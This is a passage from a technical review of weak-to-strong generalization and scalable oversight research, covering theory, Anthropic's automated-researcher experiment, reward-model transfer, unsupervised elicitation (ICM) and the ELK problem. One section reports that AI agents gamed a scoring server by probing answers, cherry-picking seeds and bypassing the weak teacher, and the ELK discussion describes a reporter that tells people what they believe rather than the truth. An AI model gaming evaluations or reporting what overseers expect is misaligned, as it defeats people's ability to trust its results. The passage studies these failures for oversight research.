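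*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) contains a similar result for classification. When data are plentiful, the student at some point in training fits every correctly labelled example and none of the mislabelled ones. Choosing when to stop still requires outside information, because Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the stopping time includes the teacher's error and the complexity of the truth.

### Too few labels to copy the teacher

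All of these students have some advantage over their teachers, whether a better representation, more neurons or training that stops at the right time. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. The teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and both follow the same training rule until it converges. The teacher learns from correct labels with added noise, while the student learns from the teacher's answers to new inputs.

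Suppose the model has 1,000 coefficients. With 1,000 or more labelled inputs, the student can recover every coefficient and becomes an exact copy of its teacher. With 600, it keeps only the part of the teacher's solution that those inputs determine. On average, it keeps more of the solution in directions where inputs vary a lot than in directions where they vary little. If the teacher's noise lies mostly in the low-variance directions, the student loses proportionally more noise than signal and outperforms its teacher. If inputs vary equally in all directions, it loses both in the same proportion and has no advantage.

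The number of labels that works depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the i-th direction have variance i^(−α). For α between 1 and 2, any number of labels below the number of coefficients gives a gain, provided the two grow in proportion as the model becomes large. For α between 2 and about 2.4, the student also needs more than a certain fraction of that number. The student loses the signal if it has too few labels and picks up the noise again if it has too many.

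They then gave the student more features than its teacher. If labels are scarcer than features, a gain still requires an intermediate number of labels. If features are scarcer, the student needs more than a certain number of them, and extra labels help. If it has plenty of both, it copies the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher labels beyond some point reduced the gain towards zero, even when the student had much more capacity than its teacher.

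### What pretraining contributes

Limiting training helps only if the student learns the truth before the teacher's mistakes. Pretraining is the most plausible reason a language model would do so. Yao and colleagues tested real checkpoints and also proved a result for a model that has to find one hidden direction in a d-dimensional space. The correct labels depend only on this direction, and the teacher points partly towards it. When d is large, a student that starts at random is almost perpendicular to the hidden direction. If the task is hard enough and the number of examples is proportional to d, this student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels.

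Pretraining gives the student a better starting direction, which the theory models as the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that lies close enough to the truth, then after T steps

expected squared distance to truth ≤ s·D₀ + (1 − s)·D∞,

apart from a term that vanishes as d grows. D₀ depends on how close the student must start, and s shrinks from 1 as training continues, which moves the bound towards D∞. This final value includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ limits the teacher's bias and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards the truth. More training cannot bring the bound below that level.

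For three common types of network unit, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, although simulations worked from as far as about 50 degrees. The bound also doesn't compare the student with the teacher, so a student can satisfy it without outperforming the teacher. The evidence that students outperform their teachers comes from the simulations and the language model experiments.

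Awano and Suzuki (2026) model elicitation in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They treat the reward as a sum of tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. In pretraining, the student has learned which small subspace, of dimension s, contains the target task's direction, but not the direction itself. The student generates inputs concentrated in that subspace, has the weak model score them, and adjusts its features to fit a transformed version of the scores.

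The student finds the direction in about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the dimension of the subspace. With 10,000 input dimensions and a 100-dimensional subspace, that is on the order of 1,000 steps, whereas any method that doesn't know the subspace needs on the order of 10,000 examples. The student also keeps the features it uses for other tasks, which ordinary fine-tuning can destroy when they resemble the target.

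This theorem gives a precise form of the elicitation hypothesis, in which the teacher supplies a direction within a subspace the student already knows. It shows that the student learns quickly and forgets little, but not that the student ends up more accurate than its teacher. The teacher's errors and the share of inputs that concern other tasks limit the accuracy the theorem guarantees.

### Demski's objection and his repair

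Abram Demski, who predicted a human-level ceiling for the method in a November 2025 forum post, doubts that the gains can last as students become more capable. A strong enough student's hypotheses should include an accurate model of the weak teacher. Given enough labels, the student should settle on that hypothesis, because nothing else predicts the labels as well.

Demski illustrates the gains seen so far with a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences learns the intended text, because none of those sentences contain the typos, but a reader who can also model the typist will learn to predict them. He accepts that modelling the teacher this way may require a much stronger model, just as emulating an old games console takes far more computing power than the console had. He also warns that imitation will become easier if the pretraining data contain a lot of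 text from models like the teacher.

The theories agree with him about the limit. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory, the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher once labels and features are plentiful. In Oliveira and Paquette's, it does so if training never stops. The misfit inequality guarantees no gain for a student that can represent the teacher exactly, because its misfit is 0. In Yao and colleagues' longer simulations, the student's error fell below the teacher's and then slowly rose back towards it.

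They do not show that a more capable student must reach this limit sooner. Oliveira and Paquette's student is infinitely wide and still outperforms its teacher if training stops in time. Burns and colleagues' larger students also copied fewer mistakes than their smaller ones, though only within the range of sizes tested.

Demski's fix is to make each label count for less. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, learning that a claim is true raises its probability to 1. He would instead have a weak label multiply the odds, for example from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises the probability from 67 to 80 percent. Ten such labels for the same claim would still multiply its odds by 1,024, so he also limits the teacher's total influence by making each label count for much less than the one before. If the first label doubles the odds and each later label has half the effect of the one before on a logarithmic scale,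 even infinitely many labels cannot multiply the odds by more than 4.

Early stopping and a limited number of labels already work somewhat like this, and for both there are proofs that a student can gain. The proofs also show that limiting the labels' influence helps only if the student learns the truth before the mistakes, a condition the repair leaves out. The systematic teacher's labels give no reason to reject the three wrong groups, so if the labels' influence is limited, the student would answer according to what it believed beforehand. The limit also has to reflect how trustworthy the teacher is, which the developer may not know. Demski acknowledges that he has not worked out the formal details, and that the repair offers no extra hope of superhuman performance.

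The theories don't settle whether the student's ceiling is near the best human work. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can represent the truth, Yao and colleagues that pretraining points roughly towards it, and Awano and Suzuki that the student already knows the right subspace. Under these assumptions, the student has the components of a correct answer, but the pretraining data need not contain finished examples of one. A new combination of learned features could in principle exceed anything in the data. Demski similarly notes that a network's built-in tendencies might let it surpass human work, though these tendencies would not be humanlike.

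### What an overseer could check

Some of the conditions are easy to check without correct answers. The developer chooses how many weak labels to use and how long to train, and can measure whether the student treats paraphrases alike. The developer can also see where the student disagrees with the teacher, but needs correct answers to tell whether the student is fixing the teacher's errors or making its own.

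Li and Cai (2026) prove this with a small example in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Each input has three features, u, z and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher's output is 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z, and its mean squared disagreement with the teacher is 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, dropping v raises the mean squared error from 3.25 for the teacher to 4.25 for the student. If the truth is −(u/2 + v), dropping v lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. A developer without correct labels would see the same data in both cases, however many inputs they collected.

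Checking the other conditions also requires some correct labels. To measure c, Lang and colleagues had to separate the examples the teacher had labelled correctly from those it had not. Finding the worst possible set of examples is computationally infeasible, so they retrained the student on different samples and took the smallest value of c they found. Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of a linear probe on a pretrained model predicted how well the model would later learn from weak labels, explaining about 90 percent of the variation in one set of tests. But training and scoring the probe also requires correct labels.

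A modest number of correct labels may be enough to tell whether training on weak labels helps. For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the number needed grows with 1/γ², where γ is the size of the gain or loss, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many labels. In their simulations, about 100 correct labels gave a 90 percent chance of judging every candidate set of weak labels correctly when judging every candidate involved the same statistical question. When the questions were independent, the number rose from 175 for two candidates to 749 for 256. These figures come from synthetic data, so they indicate how the number of labels grows rather than how many a language model would need.

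Correct labels also help only with the kinds of input they cover, and later experiments have measured failures when the data change. Even without such a change, a random sample can miss rare cases. If a type of input occurs once in 1,000, a sample of 500 has about a 61 percent chance of containing none. If the sample contains none, the student could have learned the teacher's mistake on every input of that type and the check would still show a gain.

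## Anthropic's automated search for better methods, and whether gains transfer

The theories explain when training on weak labels can work, but they do not provide a method that works well. In April 2026, Anthropic published an attempt to find one by running a very large number of experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, tested them and built on each other's results. Part of the work took place in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

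The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Some test questions came from the two datasets used for training, and others from two different datasets.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. That took about 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

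Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code, and access to a server that returned the PGR of any predictions it submitted. The workspaces contained no correct labels. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, or just under 0.7. A fixed workflow also worsened results, because it pushed the agents into full experiments before they tried an idea on a small scale.

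### What the best methods did

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, but do not identify the one that reached 0.97. The method that scored 0.93 relies on the fact that the better of two responses stays the better one when their order is swapped. It has five steps:

1. Train a probe on the student's internal activations to find a direction along which its verdicts reverse when the responses swap places. This needs no labels, but it leaves open which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
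2. Compare the probe's verdict with the teacher's label on each example. Give examples on which they agree a high weight and the rest a very low one.
3. Fine-tune the student once on a sample drawn according to these weights, with each pair in both orders.
4. Make small random changes to the student's trainable weights, and move towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent across the two orders.
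5. Repeat with 16 random seeds and combine the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

The fourth step uses a score that requires no correct answers. Let p be the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and q its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score for that pair is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that favours whichever response comes first might have p and q both at 0.9, and would score only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But a student that always prefers the longer response could get a perfect score, since length does not depend on order. The method therefore works only if the student's most consistent preference is also the correct one, and the teacher's labels are meant to steer the student towards it.

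The method that scored 0.78 estimates how much to trust each weak label. Before any training, it prompts the student to judge which response is better, using several prompts and both response orders. It then estimates the teacher's error rates by finding those that make the teacher's labels most probable given the student's predictions. Using these rates, it combines each prediction with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives A an 80 percent chance of being better, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher picks B 60 percent of the time when B is better and 40 percent of the time when A is, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2.7:1, or 73 percent. With a more reliable teacher, at 95 and 5 percent, A's chance would fall to 17 percent. The student trains on these revised labels, and the method repeats the estimate twice with the student's new predictions.

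The other three methods are simpler. The first scored 0.75 and trains on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own grouping of similar inputs, much as the theory of neighbouring examples would suggest. The second scored 0.68 and trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then more gently on all of them. The third scored 0.62 and softens the labels on examples from which the student learns little during a trial run.

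Four of the five methods use information from the student model to decide which weak labels to trust. This fits the elicitation hypothesis, and it means these methods help little when the student has no useful information about which labels are correct.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

The search depended on correct answers. The agents never saw them directly, but every PGR score revealed something about them, and the agents could request unlimited scores. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into something closer to a validation set, the data a developer uses to choose between methods. The hope is to find a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, so its performance on new tasks matters more than the 0.97.

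The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions were correct and whether programs were correct. They let themselves tune settings but not change the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy use of the student's predictions from before training, which were much poorer on code.

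The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of how helpful responses were. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the error-rate method, which had scored 0.78, so the test provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.93.

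The failure occurred because the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels when the researchers asked it to choose between two responses with a single letter. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, since they did not let the model reason before choosing. A developer could detect weak preferences without having any correct answers, so this condition is easier to check than most. Strong preferences would not be enough, though, because they could also be wrong.

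### Entries that bypassed the teacher

Some of the agents' entries raised PGR without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually correct.

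Other entries exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its answer to only one test question and see whether PGR rose. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, correcting one answer raises PGR by 0.005, so two submissions are enough to reveal a label. Agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

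Anthropic disqualified the entries it identified as hacks. The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Choosing the best of many methods also differs only in degree from choosing the luckiest of many seeds, so luck probably still accounts for part of the 0.97 result.

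PGR can reward these entries because its formula does not depend on whether the weak teacher contributed anything. Running a program to check it defeats the purpose of the coding task, which stands in for problems where no such check exists. Tests on different data did not expose every shortcut. On mathematics and code, entries that relied on patterns in the datasets also did well on harder test questions that the researchers had set aside from a different distribution.

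Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from coming up with ideas to designing evaluations. They could still understand the agents' methods, and checking those methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to become harder if agents optimise only for scores. In August 2026, Anthropic extended the approach to public benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception.

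### Preferences from a different source

A reward model has to judge responses unlike those it trained on, because the assistant's responses change as the assistant learns. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests how well reward models do this, using three preference datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In each run, the researchers trained a teacher and student on one dataset and tested them on the other two in its group. The teacher and student were either Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively, or Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion.

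Accuracy can drop severely on a different dataset. When the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences on varied tasks, the student scored 75.7 percent on new questions from that dataset, and its teacher scored 74.0. On Anthropic Helpful, another set of human preferences, the student scored 54.4 percent, barely better than guessing, and the teacher scored 53.0.

The teachers also got worse, so the students usually kept their lead. With plain fine-tuning, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers. Its average lead across all 24 was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data. The title's warning therefore applies more to the student's accuracy than to whether it improves on its teacher.

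Weak labels caused only a small part of the loss. On unfamiliar data, the students averaged 6.4 points below strong models trained on correct labels from the target dataset. Strong models trained on correct labels from the *original* dataset were 5.2 points below, so the weak labels account for the remaining 1.2, and better labels from the same narrow source would have helped little.

Scores on familiar data can also lead a developer to choose the wrong method. In the HelpSteer3 case, the confidence loss from OpenAI's experiment scored 71.9 percent on familiar questions, worse than the teacher, but 61.0 percent on Anthropic Helpful, more than six points better than plain fine-tuning.

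The researchers' remedy, called ANCHOR, penalises the student for moving its internal representations far from where pretraining left them. For each response it adds

λ × (mean squared difference between the student's final-layer activations and those of a frozen copy)

to the usual loss. A small λ of 0.0001 worked best of the three values they tried. In the HelpSteer3 case, accuracy rose to 77.6 percent on familiar questions and 61.2 on Anthropic Helpful. Over all transfers, the loss due to weak labels fell from 1.2 points to 0.2, for about 14 percent more training time in a representative run.

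ANCHOR could not address most of the other 5.2 points, and it did not always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, while a student trained with plain fine-tuning matched its teacher. The datasets also differ in their prompts, response lengths and raters, so the experiment cannot show which difference lowers performance.

### Confident mistakes in the teacher's blind spots

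An average can hide where the errors fall. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) looks for comparisons where the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is undecided. These errors would be especially hard for an overseer to catch because it has no firm judgment of its own to compare with the student's.

The researchers split each of two preference datasets into three equal parts. They trained the teacher on human preferences in the first part, used it to label the second for the student, and tested both models on the third. They trained teachers by either RLHF or supervised fine-tuning (here, imitating the preferred responses), and students by either RLAIF or the same kind of imitation.

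The researchers measured a model's confidence by taking the average log-probability per token of the response people preferred, subtracting that of the rejected one, and converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 means the model favours the wrong response. An error counts as a blind-spot error if the student's number is below 0.25 and the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives blind-spot errors as a share of all the student's errors.

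| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

RLAIF students always had a larger share of blind-spot errors than imitation students with the same kind of teacher. The teacher's effect was less consistent. Among RLAIF students, the RLHF teacher led to far more of these errors on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the imitation teacher led to more on HH-RLHF.

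Osooli and colleagues propose using the variance of the student's confidence as an early warning of blind-spot errors. Across the eight settings, its rank correlation with the share of these errors was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of a blind-spot error, which requires the student's confidence to be far from 0.5. In the imitation-only setting on PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviation of the student's confidence was about 0.12, so few of its answers could be that far from 0.5. In the most extreme setting, it was about 0.30. A student needs some spread in its confidence to make confident judgments, whether correct or mistaken.

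The researchers call these errors "deception", but the measure involves no intention to deceive. They did not compare these students with ones trained on correct labels, so the figures do not show how many of the errors come from weak supervision. They present the correlations as exploratory because they used only eight settings and only Llama models.

### When overseer and model make the same mistakes

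An overseer can also miss an error because it makes the same one. Suppose a model and its overseer each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of the questions, and the overseer will accept the model's wrong answers there. If they always err on the same questions, the overseer will accept every wrong answer the model gives. Comparing their answers would not reveal these errors, because the two would never disagree.

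Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues devised a similarity measure, CAPA, that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

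Students gained less from teachers that resembled them. Across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity before training and the student's improvement was −0.85. Most of this reflects differences in accuracy between teacher and student. After correcting for those differences, the correlation was −0.35.

The usual ceiling, the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, may also be too low. The students began with an average accuracy of 75.1 percent and reached 82.5 percent after weak-to-strong training, against a ceiling of 86.3 percent. But either the ceiling model or the weak teacher was right on 89.2 percent of the questions, so a student that combined their knowledge perfectly could do better. No method is yet known to do this, and some of the teacher's extra correct answers are luck.

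Similarity also distorts verdicts when a model acts as judge. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from its own family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent versus 41 percent).

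This problem may grow with capability. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The data end in early 2025 and show only a correlation, so they do not establish a cause or guarantee that the trend will continue. If it does, overseers will become less useful as sources of independent judgment as they become more accurate.

### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

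Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to avoid using weak labels on questions the student can already answer. They first have the student answer questions from ARC, a separate science dataset, and check its answers against the correct ones. They then use the results to train a classifier that estimates the probability that the student knows the answer to a question.

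On the target task, the student trains on its own answer when this probability is above 0.8. Otherwise, it trains on 0.9 times the teacher's label plus 0.1 times a weighted average of the labels of other questions, with more similar questions given more weight.

The researchers tested the method with Qwen-14B as the student, on science questions (SciQ), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR.

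| Teacher and task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Selective labels did best in all six cases, but they used correct ARC labels that the other two methods lacked. In one control, the student learned from the ARC labels in the same way but trained on all of the teacher's labels. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, this control gave PGRs of 0.64, 0.33 and 0.30. Replacing and adjusting labels therefore added between 0.06 and 0.15, and the extra training on ARC accounts for much of the rest.

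The method works only if the classifier remains accurate on the new task. A standard test is how often the classifier ranks a question the student got right above one the student got wrong, where guessing scores 50 percent. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 89 percent on SciQ and about 80 percent on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48 percent on school mathematics. A classifier trained on mathematics scored 69 percent there, so part of the failure came from the change of task. When the classifier scores near 50 percent, the method would choose almost at random which of the student's answers to treat as correct, and training would reinforce the student's mistakes. A developer would need some correct answers from the new task to detect this.

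### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

A developer with several possible teachers might choose the most accurate, but the student may not learn all of a teacher's errors. For the linear students that Li and Cai study, which lose whatever part of a teacher's output they cannot represent,

student's error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the teacher's error.

They give an example of two teachers that each have an average squared error of 5, where one leaves the student with an error of 3 and the other with an error of 6. This would happen if the student's error with correct labels were 2, and it inherited 1 of the first teacher's 5 and 4 of the second's. A less accurate teacher can therefore be better if the student cannot reproduce its errors. In one of their simulations with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to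 the student was only 0.34.

Choosing between teachers, like checking whether weak labels help at all, requires some correct labels. If the developer may mix the teachers' labels in any proportions, the expected extra error from choosing the mixture imperfectly is at most

v × d / n,

where n is the number of correct labels, v limits how widely they vary, and d is at most one less than the number of teachers. With five teachers, 200 labels and v equal to 1, this is 4/200 = 0.02. The size of the student's representation does not enter the formula, so a larger student would not by itself need more labels.

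These results may not carry over to language models, because fine-tuning can change a model's representation and therefore which errors it inherits. Choosing a teacher also helps only if the teachers make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, a developer may gain little from choosing among many teachers.

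## Eliciting what a model knows without a weak supervisor

Most of the methods that Anthropic's agents found use the student's own predictions or representations to decide which weak labels to trust. If weak labels only direct a model to knowledge it already has, a developer might be able to drop them. In unsupervised elicitation, a model labels the training examples itself and then trains on those labels. This also tests the elicitation hypothesis. The labels add no outside knowledge, so any improvement should come from what the model already knew.

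### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM). The developer supplies a list of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful than Response B", without saying which are true. ICM then searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score, where

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

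To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the pretrained model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and sums the log probabilities. Contradictions are violations of simple rules, such as that A and B cannot each be better than the other. The weight α is usually 50.

The search has five steps:

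1. Label eight claims at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability e^(Δ/T), then return to step 2.

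T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61 percent chance of acceptance when T is 10, but less than 1 percent when T is 1. The search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels early on, and it accepts fewer changes that lower the score later.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
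2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one statement in each pair must be true. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | Contradictions | Score |
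|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

Suppose the search has reached the third row and picks statement 3. The model gives "false" a higher probability than "true", but "false" contradicts the label on statement 4, so the algorithm compares the two consistent combinations of labels. Labeling statement 4 "true" produces the first row and raises the score by 220 points.

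The last row has the best score because identical labels are easy to predict and the penalty for contradictions is small. The algorithm therefore repairs contradictions directly. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in place.

The second row reverses every correct answer and is still fairly coherent. It ranks below the first only because the pretrained model associates harmlessness with honesty. Nothing else in the procedure distinguishes the correct labels from the reversed ones.

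### Results against human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Untrained model | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
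| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (single human raters) |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | about 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) |

The blog task matters most for oversight because people are bad at it. Five annotators averaged about 60 percent accuracy, so ICM elicited an ability well beyond that of the people who might have labeled the data.

The researchers also trained two reward models from Claude Sonnet 4, one on ICM labels and one on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, and used each to train an assistant. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. In direct tests of the reward models, however, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. It scored 66 percent on two hard test sets where most of the reward models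 scored close to chance. It apparently learned something from good human labels that ICM could not elicit.

Much simpler methods recover most of the same gains. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap between the untrained model and the same model prompted with many correct examples. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so they must help by showing the model what the task looks like. A better method used the model's predictions as examples in the next prompt and removed contradictions between rounds. It recovered 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

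Part of the original gap may have been due to a formatting error. The prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of a word. The TruthfulQA result also used some outside information, since its consistency rule grouped answers by whether they were actually correct. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to one question about European cities, so the rule required them to share a label. If the model labelled one of them as wrong, it had to label the others as wrong too.

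Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM with the published code and original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled 256 examples. A developer without correct answers to check the labels against wouldn't have known when to stop the search.

Their simple methods also stopped improving with more data. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly 10 points with correct labels, but not at all with most of the unsupervised methods. The researchers attribute the difference to larger training runs teaching the model new things, which elicitation by definition cannot do.

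### When the model knows the answer but not the question

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, so they counted the poem containing the word "sun" as the better one in each pair. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter model can surely detect the word "sun", but its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. In the researchers' terms, the preference for sun poems was not salient to the model.

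The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives this condition a mathematical form. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set, predicting each answer from those before it. (ICM predicts each label from all the others, so it is a close relative, not an exact case.) The learner then maximises its accuracy on N correct labels minus the penalty

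√[(2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

Here b is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 correct labels and δ at 0.05, a set that takes 20 bits has a penalty of 0.15, and one that takes 100 bits has a penalty of 0.32.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the worst-case guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates correct answers. If the model instead assigns high probability to a tidy but wrong set of answers, the penalty favours that set. The formula also needs some correct labels, and the researchers only conjecture about when a search without them would reach the same result.

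### Two kinds of reporter

The most troubling alternative to a model that reports the truth is one that reports what people believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

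The developers therefore add a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters could result:

- The **direct translator** finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

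If the people label every training scene correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training and have the same training loss. If a thief fools the people in even one training scene, the human simulator fits the labels better. In deployment, when a plan involves tampering that nobody could detect, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

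Christiano and colleagues looked for a training penalty that would always favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity could do this when translating is simpler than simulating a person, as looking up a location probably is. But the translation gets longer as the predictor becomes more detailed, while the person being simulated stays the same, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. Another idea is to compare answers across scenes, such as two nearly identical thefts of which only one is visible. But a bad reporter could give whatever answers look consistent under the checks people can apply.

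The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

These worst-case arguments show that the penalties don't guarantee that training will avoid human simulators, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them. Christiano estimated the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

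The same problem applies to ICM. People's mistaken beliefs can be as coherent as the truth, and a pretrained model's training data contains many of them. Labels that match what people believe could therefore score as well as the correct labels.

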